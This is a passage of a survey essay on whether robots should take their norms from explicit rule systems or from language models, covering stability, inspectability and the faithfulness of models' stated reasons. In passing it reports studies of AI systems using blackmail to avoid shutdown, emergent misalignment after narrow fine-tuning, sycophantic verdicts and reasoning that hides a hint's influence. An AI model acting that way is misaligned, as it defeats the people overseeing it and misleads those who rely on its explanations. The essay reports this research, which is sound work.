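A norm learned this way is readable, but it may still be wrong. More recently, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little had programs learn from simulated supermarket shoppers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needed about 50 hours to learn how to fetch a basket. The reward it recovered gave 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and subtracted one point per step. The demonstrator had also been penalized 50 points for each norm violation during training, but the reported result does not include that penalty.

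The explicit learner was much faster and broke no norms. It counted an action as obligatory in a square if every shopper it had seen there took that action, and as forbidden if none did. On this basis it found an obligation in 278 of the 349 squares it had to consider. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that such an "obligation", for example to step north from a particular floor tile, may simply be the best move rather than a rule of the supermarket. Someone reading the list could spot the mistake, which is an advantage over a reward function, but the learner itself did not distinguish norms from other regularities in the shoppers' behavior.

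### From behaviour to text

Language models learn mostly from text, which considerably weakens some of these objections. People write "do not steal", explain why, complain about thieves and argue over hard cases. A hospital manual can include a one-line ban on repeated doses, which a robot could not learn by watching the pharmacy. Reasons and hypothetical cases, which Arnold and colleagues found missing from behaviour, are also common in text.

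The proof about the corridor doesn't apply to language models either. A language model works from all the text it is given, so if that text includes the fact that the robot has just left the patient's room, the model can use it. Kasenberg and colleagues conceded that neural networks have this kind of memory, but they also named a drawback, which language models share.

The objection about bad examples does carry over. Arnold and colleagues had already cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon sounded like a Nazi. In a paper on joining descriptive and prescriptive ethics, Taylor Olson of Northwestern University argued more generally that a system learning its norms purely from data has to "get lucky with ethical inputs". Developers can improve the odds by choosing the data. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*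 (2021) proposes using a model of what a society expects to bias a reward-driven program towards acceptable actions. The model covers only the norms of the group it represents, and somebody has to choose that group.

After the first stage of training, developers commonly adjust language models using rewards based on people's judgements of their answers, a method that *HAVA* (2025) classes with IRL as data-driven. A judgement that one answer is better than another need not record which norm made it better, or how much that norm matters. In *HAVA*'s reinforcement learning experiments, which did not involve language models, a purely data-driven program might break safety or legal norms because it gave all norms equal weight, while a purely rule-based one behaved unsocially.

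A system can also state a norm without being bound by it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes simulations in which AI systems with harmless business goals used blackmail to avoid being shut down, while acknowledging that this was unethical. The paper suggests that norms learned in training can become "variables in a strategic calculation". The shoplifting program had the same problem, except that these systems could describe the norm they were breaking.

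### The spirit of a norm

By 2023 members of the group were also criticising rigid rules. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, an article in AI Magazine, Arnold and Scheutz argue that work on machine ethics had overlooked the difference between what a norm literally requires and its purpose. They fault data-driven value alignment for this oversight, but also say that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm.

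Suppose the patient in the invented pharmacy vomited a minute after swallowing the tablet. The record still lists the dose as "received", so the ban on repeated doses applies. But the ban is meant to prevent an overdose, and there may be little danger of one here. A sensible assistant would tell the pharmacist what happened and ask whether to give another tablet.

Watching more pharmacists would not resolve this. The robot might see a pharmacist give a second dose after one patient vomits but withhold it from another because the first tablet had been in the stomach for an hour. To understand the difference, the robot would need to know what the norm protects and how the body absorbs medicines. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that capturing the spirit of a norm takes both common-sense inference and learning from data.

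A robot that may depart from a rule whenever it judges that obeying would not serve the rule's purpose is harder to predict than one that sticks to the rule, and it may misjudge the purpose. When a pharmacy robot judges that a rule's purpose calls for an exception, the safest response is probably to ask a person rather than dispense the medicine.

### Too many norms, and too many exceptions

The rule could include an exception for the vomited tablet, and others for a tablet dropped on the floor, a record entered for the wrong patient, and a dose that the doctor deliberately split in two. Each exception then needs its own conditions, such as how long ago the patient vomited, and it isn't obvious when the list would be complete.

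Obligations are also hard to express in logic, because they are not true or false in the way ordinary statements are. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes that many logics, including linear temporal logic, have difficulty with the consequences, even in everyday systems such as driving rules. It also gives the example of a self-driving car that obeys every safety constraint but drives so oddly or rudely that other drivers react dangerously.

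Exceptions make the larger problem of coverage worse. Malle asked readers of Robohub to pick ten random words from the dictionary, think of the norms connected with each, and then consider how those norms vary with the situation and the people involved. Nobody is going to enter all of that by hand. He replied that robots would have limited roles, so a robot in a home for the elderly can learn how to behave there without learning the norms of a kindergarten.

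That answer is fair for a robot that carries trays along one corridor, but even roles that seem narrow can involve many norms. The simulated supermarket used by Scheutz and Little checks for 12 norm violations, including shoplifting, blocking the exit, leaving a cart unattended and standing too close to people. The list omits jumping the queue, opening a packet to taste what is inside, and ignoring a shopper who cannot reach the top shelf. A home-help robot that cooks, receives visitors and minds a child would have several such roles in an afternoon.

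Even a complete list would depend on perception. The care robot's norm refers to "consent given", and the simulation supplies that fact. A real patient may nod, mumble, or say yes while pulling an arm away. Connecting a symbol to what the robot perceives, known as grounding, is a separate problem. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot may not have such facts ready-made, but point out that IRL usually needs them too. They suggest that a neural network might learn to extract the facts from raw sensory data, though this would make the system harder to interpret. A person could then read the rule about consent, but not how the robot decides that somebody has consented.

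### Whether a robot should follow the norms it learns

Critics of norm-compliant robots have objected that even a robot which had learned all of a community's norms might behave badly, because people follow many norms that are unfair, obsolete or privately unpopular.

Some problems depend on who chooses the norms. A receptionist robot designed by one cultural group might ask every visitor to uncover their face and offend a Muslim woman who wears a veil. If experts choose, the robot may impose standards on adults who never agreed to them, for example by ignoring any order that contains a swear word. A majority vote could leave 49 per cent of users with a robot they think behaves wrongly, and majorities have supported segregation.

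A subtler weakness of asking or watching people is that a robot can learn norms they follow but don't endorse. Students may drink heavily because each mistakenly believes that the others approve. A survey would record a norm of heavy drinking, and this would be correct by the group's own definition, because people follow the norm and expect others to. The robot would then help sustain a custom that most of the students dislike. Similarly, people in a workplace may sincerely believe in equality but, out of habit, still ask for a male voice on the robot that gives orders.

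Norms also change. Handshakes went from polite to reckless within weeks in 2020. A robot that learns from observation cannot easily tell whether the first person to refuse a handshake is being rude or following a new norm. Robots may also change norms, as when people who give voice assistants curt commands start to speak that way to each other.

Nearly all of this also applies to norms from a language model. Its training text favours the communities that write most, contains decades of outdated advice and reflects what people say in public. Its developers' choices about its behaviour affect far more people than the choices of one hospital's norm committee. A model may do slightly better on norms that people privately dislike, since people complain about them anonymously online. The clearest difference is that someone who recognises the receptionist's rule about faces as a problem can find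 it and delete it, whereas a model has no entry to delete and they would have to add an instruction instead.

Malle said a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. This doesn't help much when the community is divided, and children grow up to reject some of what they learned. Olson proposes giving norm-learning systems moral guard rails, which are basic norms that no amount of bad testimony can override. These would prevent a system from learning segregation from a majority that favours it, though somebody must still decide which norms count as basic. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) address outdated norms in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, which presents a way to plan with norms that change. They say earlier work on norm-guided planning had ignored such changes. The critics, who did not want researchers to stop building such robots,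 recommended involving users, including minorities, and asking whether people endorse a norm or only go along with it.

In practice, the explicit systems of the time held too few norms for most of these problems to arise. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was still no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Scheutz and Little, looking back on the group's temporal-logic methods, say the methods came with formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a program could work out which of two conflicting rules to break and explain the choice, but somebody still had to supply the rules. Language models were a possible source, and some of the same researchers later used them to propose norms for an explicit system to check.

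## 2023 to 2026: the objection that language models hold no stable or inspectable norms

In robot experiments, a hidden person often does what the software cannot yet do. Researchers call this person a Wizard, after the man behind the curtain in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. The experiments in which a robot protested about knocking down cans used one. In 2023, Williams and colleagues proposed using language models as similar substitutes, temporary components they called Scarecrows. They admitted that language models are opaque and inconsistent, but pointed out that human Wizards often are too, and that researchers use them anyway.

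That is a reasonable defence of a model in an experiment. Williams and colleagues were much more critical of using language models in robots that would work among people. They wrote that the models are "simply not designed for accuracy or normative adherence", and accused them of "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

In his 2024 interview with Tufts Now, Scheutz said he had asked ChatGPT about himself. It summarised his work well but added a book on human-robot interaction that he had never written. Such errors are hard to spot because they are plausible, as the book's title was. A model that supplies norms could make the same kind of error, for example by citing a sensible-sounding rule that a hospital doesn't have.

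The claim about design was already too strong in 2023, when developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Williams and colleagues knew about these "guard rails" but thought they often failed. The claim is clearly out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications of how their models should behave. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 572 rules from two of these documents. The objection now depends on whether models designed to follow norms actually follow them, and whether anyone can check.

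Williams and colleagues thought that the risk varied across the parts of a robot. A model that translates task descriptions into temporal logic has almost no opportunity to produce hate speech, but one that answers users in free text has many. They also list norm violation response among the places where the risks differ. This is when a robot replies to someone who has broken a norm or asked it to break one. In the invented pharmacy, it would be the robot's answer to the request for a repeated dose. A bad answer could do lasting harm, because people find robots persuasive, and a robot that talks can influence what they consider right.

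The 2023 paper also recommended that researchers report which version of a model they used, with what prompts and further training, why they used a model at all, what ethical risks it posed, and how they would eventually replace or validate it. A workshop in March 2024 continued this work, and the full reporting guidelines appeared online in 2025. There, Matuszek and colleagues identify five groups with a stake in such research and discuss what each needs to know. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, still found prompt design in the field underspecified and proposed an eight-part template. Good documentation of what researchers put into a model helps another laboratory repeat an experiment, but nobody can work out from it which norms the robot will apply.

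### The argument from stability

Williams and colleagues raised inconsistency mainly as a problem for science: several runs of one model can lead to very different outcomes, and performance can change between versions in ways that outsiders cannot see. It takes a few more steps to turn this into an objection to models as a source of norms. No one in the group has published the argument in this form, so the following version is a reconstruction:

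1. A robot that holds a norm applies it whenever the relevant circumstances are the same.
2. Rewording a request, repeating it or installing a new version of the software does not change the relevant circumstances.
3. A language model's judgement about what to do can change when any of these things happens.
4. A language model therefore does not reliably hold norms, and a robot should not depend on one for them.

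The first premise needs a charitable reading, because people sometimes break norms they clearly hold, so an occasional lapse cannot show that a norm is absent. How often a judgement changes, and in response to what, matters more than whether it ever changes.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They retold each story in several ways, kept the underlying conflict the same, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day or one missing sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is within the range of chance, because the models contradicted themselves on 4 to 13 per cent of the dilemmas when they received the identical text several times. Retelling the story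 in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3 per cent.

The form of the question mattered even more. Structured versions of the task that differed only in details, such as where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came before the verdict, produced the same verdict in only 67.6 per cent of cases. A robot's designers make choices like these once, probably without realising that they also determine some of the robot's moral judgements.

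These figures probably overstate the problem for a robot with a clear rule to follow. The models chose among five verdicts, so a change from "no one at fault" to "other at fault" counted as a flip even though the narrator is innocent either way. Flips were also most common in ambiguous cases, where a human judge might waver too, and whether to give a patient the same dose twice is a much easier question than who is at fault in a personal dispute.

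Newer models' moral judgments change little when scenarios are reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of equivalent scenarios in different words. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, in which the choices of four models did not shift reliably across 262 reworded prompts. The paper notes that its rewordings followed templates and that other changes of wording might still have an effect.

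However, a stable verdict does not guarantee a stable norm. Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its verdict, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of duty, and compared its answers with and without reasoning beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios but its framework in 9 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the figures were 8 and 19 per cent. The first premise is about applying the same norm, and these models sometimes gave the same verdict but cited a different framework. The frameworks they named may have had little to do with how they reached their verdicts.

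A model can also be consistently wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases when the options appeared in reverse order. Further training reduced this to 6.6 per cent. But when each party to a conflict told their side, the model often agreed with whoever was speaking, and training hardly changed how often it did so (45.3 per cent before, 44.0 per cent after). Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without further training, reduced the two figures to 2.1 and 26.8 per cent. A test that only reversed the options would have shown the improvement from training but missed the model's continued tendency to agree with the speaker.

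For a robot, changes in its surroundings may matter more than changes in wording. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) found that a robot planner with written safety rules reversed its refusals in 5.68 per cent of trials after an irrelevant change in its surroundings, compared with 0.24 per cent when they repeated the same request.

Replacing a robot's language model can also change its norms. All five models agreed on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, but their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, so a manufacturer that switched suppliers would change how its robots judge contested cases. Versions from the same supplier differ too. In a matched comparison by Rhodes and Singer, GPT-4o violated 41.5 per cent of the firmest rules in OpenAI's specification and GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 per cent. Despite the improvement, a hospital that had carefully tested the old model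 would have to test the new one from the start. If the norms were stored in an explicit list, the hospital could keep that list when it installed a new planner.

For the models of late 2026, the third premise is weak on simple repetition and, at least in clear cases, on rewording. It still holds for changes of viewpoint, surroundings and version. Even a low rate of arbitrary decisions adds up on a robot that works all day. If a pharmacy robot handled 300 requests a day and irrelevant details decided 1 per cent of them, it would make three arbitrary decisions daily. Rhodes and Singer write that a system which obeys a rule in one phrasing and breaks it in another "does not have the rule, it has the phrasing". They have defined a measure of this but not yet applied it.

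### The argument from inspectability

The second argument is also a reconstruction, based on the group's case for explicit norms and on Scheutz's remark to Tufts Now that nobody knows how and why a model can answer questions no one trained it on.

1. The people responsible for a robot should be able to list its norms, find the one that guided a particular action, and change it without unknown side effects.
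2. A language model's weights contain no separate entry for each norm, so nobody can list its norms or look up the one it applied.
3. Further training can change how a model behaves, but it may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.
4. A language model should therefore not be the only place where a robot's norms are stored.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast language models with older AI systems using two operations from the older systems, Tell and Ask. Tell adds a statement to a system's store of facts and rules, where it stays until somebody removes it, and Ask makes the system reason from that store. Language models can answer questions, but they have no real equivalent of Tell. If a user writes that Costin Bădică is the new head of Google, the model can use this in the current conversation, but the next user will get the old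 answer. Similarly, if a pharmacist explained a new rule about repeated doses to a robot on Monday, the robot would not have that rule in a fresh session on Tuesday. Bădică and colleagues also acknowledge that the older systems fail when a question falls outside their rules.

One reply to the second premise is that researchers can now look inside the weights, using methods from a field called interpretability. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used these methods in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* to study how 14 fairly small open models judge conduct. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Attention heads are the components of a model that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers copied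 the output of individual heads from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

In each model they picked out the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality. These heads mattered just as much for the other kinds of norm. Removing them reduced the model's preference for the better phrase by between a fifth and a quarter, whether the pair was about cruelty or bad manners. On scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

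Liga and colleagues also examined "features", patterns of activity in a model that researchers often treat as its concepts. The features that had seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt. A feature with a reassuring label could therefore mislead someone auditing a robot.

The models did represent which standard applied. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard each phrase concerned, the models favoured the same one as human annotators 81 to 92 per cent of the time. The researchers also removed the internal signal for morality from eight models, and in seven of them the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs fell by 2 to 11 per cent.

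Interpretability researchers have found components that models use to evaluate conduct, but these components are very general. Nothing in the results corresponds to a ban on repeated doses. Disabling the heads to remove one bad norm would also weaken the model's judgement of theft, rudeness and poor reasoning. The study compared kinds of norms and did not search for individual ones, so it does not prove that they can't be found. But no one has yet produced anything like a list of a model's norms, so the second premise stands.

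A 2025 finding gives the third premise unusually vivid support. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, can change its behaviour far outside that set. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was explained as being for a security course, so the intention implied by the examples apparently mattered more than the code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such wide effects.

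Researchers have learned how to prevent some of this misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of internal directions that exist before fine-tuning and seem to carry something like a character. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition. The method is therefore useful to developers who know in advance which side effect to look for, but does little for an owner who notices a problem in a finished robot.

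Repairs made while a model is running are also incomplete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and made it less honest. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran made it more honest than the original model, but at least 20 per cent of its answers were still misaligned.

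Explicit systems have side effects too. In the pharmacy example, counting violations by the minute made the planner choose a second dose, and a careless "you may" could delete a ban for every patient. Stored norms therefore do not always meet the standard set by the first premise. But they do let a person look for such effects beforehand by changing one norm, running the planner on known cases and seeing which other norm now determines the outcome.

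### Rules that people can read

One compromise is to write the norms down and give them to the model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, does this with "robot constitutions", lists of plain-English rules placed before every request. Because the rules are supplied each time, the robot does not lose them between requests. Sermanet and colleagues recommend constitutions because people can read and modify them.

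They also had models write most of the rules. Starting from an ordinary picture from a home or office, one model generates a hazard, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another edits it into the picture. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A merging step filters thousands of these rules, keeping those that add something new without creating an ethical conflict. In an optional last step, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and adds a qualification. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

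This solves much of the coverage problem of explicit systems, and it produces a list that anyone can read. But reading the list does not show that it governs what the robot does. On Sermanet and colleagues' benchmark, the model's answers matched people's judgements 83.6 per cent of the time without any constitution and 87.7 per cent with the best one, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the written rules.

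To separate the effect of the rules from the model's own moral judgements, Sermanet and colleagues instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. Without a constitution, agreement with people fell to 33.6 per cent. Asimov's three laws raised it to 65.1 per cent, and the best generated constitution raised it to 80.9 per cent. Written rules can therefore steer a model, and detailed rules generally do so better than vague ones, which leave the model to decide what counts as harm.

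The constitution that did best overall is about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues concede that this is too long for people to read and analyse. A list of 32 rules did almost as well. It is about 12,500 characters long, and a hospital committee could read it in 15 minutes.

The effect of editing even a short list of rules is hard to predict. Averaged over the normal and reversed tests, ten rounds of amendments raised the score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 81.3 per cent, while the same procedure lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent. Each amendment was in plain English and had a sensible purpose, but someone reading only the text could not have known which list would improve.

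In a live demonstration, the system refused to approve cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items and it classed the banana as fragile. The rule is readable and worth keeping. The mistake was in the interpretation, which took place inside the model and remains opaque. In a system like DIARC, "the banana is fragile" would have to be a stored fact or follow from one, and a person could find and correct that fact. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that constitutions need a model's common sense to interpret them. They are right, but a constitution can then be no more predictable than that common sense. Google's later report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including separate low-level systems that prevent collisions.

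The specifications that companies publish for their chatbots raise the same doubt on a larger scale. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20 per cent between different companies' models in how reliably they followed their makers' guidelines. Rhodes and Singer tested each firm rule with four prompts, one of them adversarial. GPT-4o broke 70.7 per cent of the firm rules in OpenAI's specification at least once, whereas Claude Haiku broke none of those in Anthropic's and Claude Sonnet broke 9.1 per cent. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than the version of the specification in the test, and all the models did worse on OpenAI's document. But a customer who had read both documents could not have told from the text which one described its model accurately.

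### Whether people store their norms as statements

Both arguments assume that norms can be written down and consulted. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) doubt that human norms usually work this way. They model a person's mind as something like a language model that has already absorbed a culture. It predicts what a person like this does in circumstances like these, and the prediction becomes the behaviour.

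Leibo and colleagues' theory includes explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state precisely and attend to deliberately. Most social behaviour, however, follows implicit norms, such as how far to stand from somebody in conversation, which people learn through experience and find hard to put into words. Implicit norms closely resemble what is in a language model's weights, and explicit norms closely resemble instructions in its prompt. If they are right, a robot might behave appropriately most of the time without any stored rules, and requiring it to list all its norms would hold it to a standard that no human could meet.

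Malle's surveys are only a partial answer. Participants had little trouble typing norms for a library or a boardroom, but such a survey can collect only the norms people are able to express. It would miss the norm for how far apart people stand when they talk.

Leibo and colleagues defend the theory chiefly as a simpler alternative to the view that people follow norms to maximise some reward. DIARC does not rest on that view, and the DIARC group's own papers criticised learning from rewards. The theory also leaves the demand for stability in place. Leibo and colleagues stress that people enforce norms consistently even when they cannot explain them, so a model whose verdict depends on who tells the story would still fall short of the human standard.

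There is also a practical reason to ask more of a robot than of a person. Hospitals write protocols for repeated doses rather than rely on even a good nurse's sense of what is appropriate, because a lapse can do serious harm and a new nurse may have learned different habits elsewhere. The case for pattern completion is much better for greetings and table manners than for medicines. Most of Leibo's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, as do Sermanet and colleagues. The two approaches are reasonably compatible, since a robot could have habits in its weights and written rules for what matters most.

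*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) challenges the demand for stored norms in another way, by defining a norm entirely by behaviour. A community must show a regularity in behaviour, its members' reactions must maintain that regularity, and similar communities must be able to settle on different ones. The definition doesn't require members to represent the norm mentally in any particular way, whereas Malle and colleagues' account of compliance depends on why the agent acts.

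The behavioural definition helps language models less than it might seem to, because it applies to groups whose members can reward or punish one another, and a single robot in a pharmacy is not such a group. If the robot avoids repeated doses because of its training text, Anagnou and Salge would presumably call this an "emulated regularity", a pattern that people maintained somewhere else. The pharmacist doesn't need to know whether the robot has the norm or only copies it, but someone has to predict what the robot will do and correct it when it is wrong, however a norm is defined.

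### The opaque parts of an explicit robot

DIARC is not fully inspectable either. It gets its facts from speech recognition and vision, which on modern robots usually rely on opaque neural networks. Even the hand-written parts can be hard to follow. In a diagram of the architecture, Williams and colleagues contrast the "complexity and inscrutability" of what DIARC's language components require with the "simplicity and legibility" of an English prompt that does the same job. A nurse without training in logic may well find a robot constitution easier to inspect than DIARC.

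DIARC's reasoning gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same facts and norms, but the parser may turn a reworded request into a different logical statement or fail to parse it at all. The claim that DIARC's norms are stable therefore holds only when perception and language processing have worked correctly.

These weaknesses make the two approaches less different, but a difference remains. Suppose the robot with explicit norms gives a patient a second dose because its camera misread a label. An engineer could see from its stored facts that it mistook the box for a different medicine, and that the ban on second doses was unchanged. The engineer could then replace the label reader without changing the norms. If a language model had read the label, recalled the rule and chosen the action in a single step, the engineer would first have to find out which of the three had gone wrong.

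## Can a language model justify its actions and be held to account?

Suppose the pharmacy robot gives the patient the second dose after all. The patient's family wants to know the real reasons for the action, the head pharmacist wants the robot corrected so that it won't happen again, and the hospital's lawyer wants to know who bears the liability. People describe all three as demands for accountability, but each is a demand for something different.

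Writers on the subject often have only one of these in mind. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, are concerned with real reasons and stress that citing norms to explain itself neither excuses a robot nor makes it responsible. Malle and Scheutz's account of blame is about correction, since blame can regulate a robot's behaviour only if it affects the robot's later choices. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, asks who is responsible when a chatbot makes a false statement or breaks a promise. Browning and LeCun, in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, argue that speakers are accountable because other people can shame and shun them, which combines correction with consequences.

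### Reasons that decide and reasons that sound right

A robot with a low battery sits near its charger without moving. It seems broken until it explains that a child is in the way and that it won't risk hitting the child. Arnold and colleagues use a case like this to show why people need to hear about norms as well as causes. But the explanation is useful only if it is true. They argue that if the norm played no part in the robot's choice, citing it is "crass and manipulative".

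An explicit system can meet this standard because its planner chooses by comparing violations of stored norms, and it can give that comparison as its reason. A language model generates its reason as text, just as it generates everything else. If asked why it refused a request for a repeated dose, it would probably give a sensible answer about overdoses, but the refusal might have come from wording in the request that happened to resemble drug-seeking. Arnold and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT and mainly criticized the practice of fitting an approximate interpretation to a neural network after it has acted, but they also contrasted their robot with a chatbot that answers by prediction.

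DIARC also constructs its explanations afterwards, which makes its contrast with language models less sharp. The robot may cite an alternative plan that its planner never separately considered. Arnold and colleagues say only that such an explanation "well approximates" the robot's actual reasoning. The explanation is trustworthy because the same norms and priorities determine both it and the choice, so anyone who changes a norm changes both. The method also assumes that the robot knows everything relevant about its surroundings and that the outcomes of its actions are certain, neither of which is true in a pharmacy.

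Researchers who study language models call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, *RFEval* (2026) checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether replacing the reasoning with a contrary version affects what follows. The same kind of test works for models that control movement. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes replacing a navigation model's reasoning with a fixed passage about a right-turn exit sign while keeping the camera image and the instructions the same. If the model then turns right where it would have gone straight, the text must have caused the change.

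### How often models' stated reasons are faithful

The largest of the recent tests, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 of 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the suggested answer, almost certainly because of the hint. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

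Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. The rate depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5 per cent. This pattern is worrying for a hospital, because a pharmacy robot that gave way to a confident consultant would quite often leave the consultant out of its stated reasons.

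The percentages depend heavily on method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6 per cent. Young reports that in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher in Young's test, at 74.8 per cent, partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

Someone talking to a robot usually hears its answer but not the reasoning behind it. A rougher count by keywords found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out because the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it. Either way, an operator who wants to know why a robot acted should keep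 its reasoning as well as its spoken reply.

Newer models have the problem too. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examines decisions in which one option is to halt a deployment. The models nearly always justified their choices by expected value, weighing likely gains against likely losses. When the researchers edited the cases to test that reasoning, the decision changed in the predicted direction 74 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 88 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples are too small to rank the models. Some edits that substantially changed decisions never appeared in the explanations, although a change in tone is harder to cite than a change in a number.

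Models can be better at identifying what would have changed their verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. But one way of prompting them made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, and also less faithful. A robotics company that tuned its prompts until the explanations satisfied customers could easily make those explanations less faithful without noticing.

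### Whether people do any better

One reply is that people invent reasons too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misreport what influenced them, though later studies disagree about how often. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) allows a direct comparison. It trained two OpenAI models to choose between flats, refrigerators or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had a random set of weights for five attributes, such as price or size, but the training examples showed only the choices, not the weights.

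The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the models' choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' answers did not come from common sense about what people like. People report on their own choices about as accurately as the trained models did.

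*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests instead that training may have stored a fact about the preference alongside the preference itself, so that the model retrieves this fact without observing its own decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives some evidence that models do more than this, at least in a similar artificial task. In models whose reports were accurate, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. If that also held for ordinary decisions, engineers could check whether a model's reason was genuine without trusting the text, but nobody has shown this for a norm.

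*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can report accurately on themselves but do so inconsistently, so it is too strong to call a model's stated reason merely more text. Still, a pharmacist who hears a single explanation can't easily tell whether it is faithful or invented, because both kinds read alike. The comparison with people is fair, but hospitals don't rely on human memory either, and they make nurses write down each dose when they give it.

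A model can also explain its choice faithfully and still cite the wrong norm. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the grounds that people and models give for moral verdicts. In scenarios about duty, people most often chose the label "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent). In one group of scenarios, people most often cited the principle of keeping promises. Models cited it much less often and appealed more to harm, respect and justice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' justifications on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. Nearly all the models argued at the top two stages, about universal rights and social contracts, and some used these arguments to support choices that belonged to a lower stage.

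*Justifiability and AI*, by contrast, denies that faithfulness matters for justification. The paper distinguishes motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. The danger of an overdose justifies refusing a second dose, whatever happened inside the robot. This argument is correct if the question is whether this refusal was right. But the pharmacist cannot tell from it whether the robot will refuse again tomorrow when a different person asks in different words, which is mostly what people who work beside a robot need to know.

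### What people want to hear

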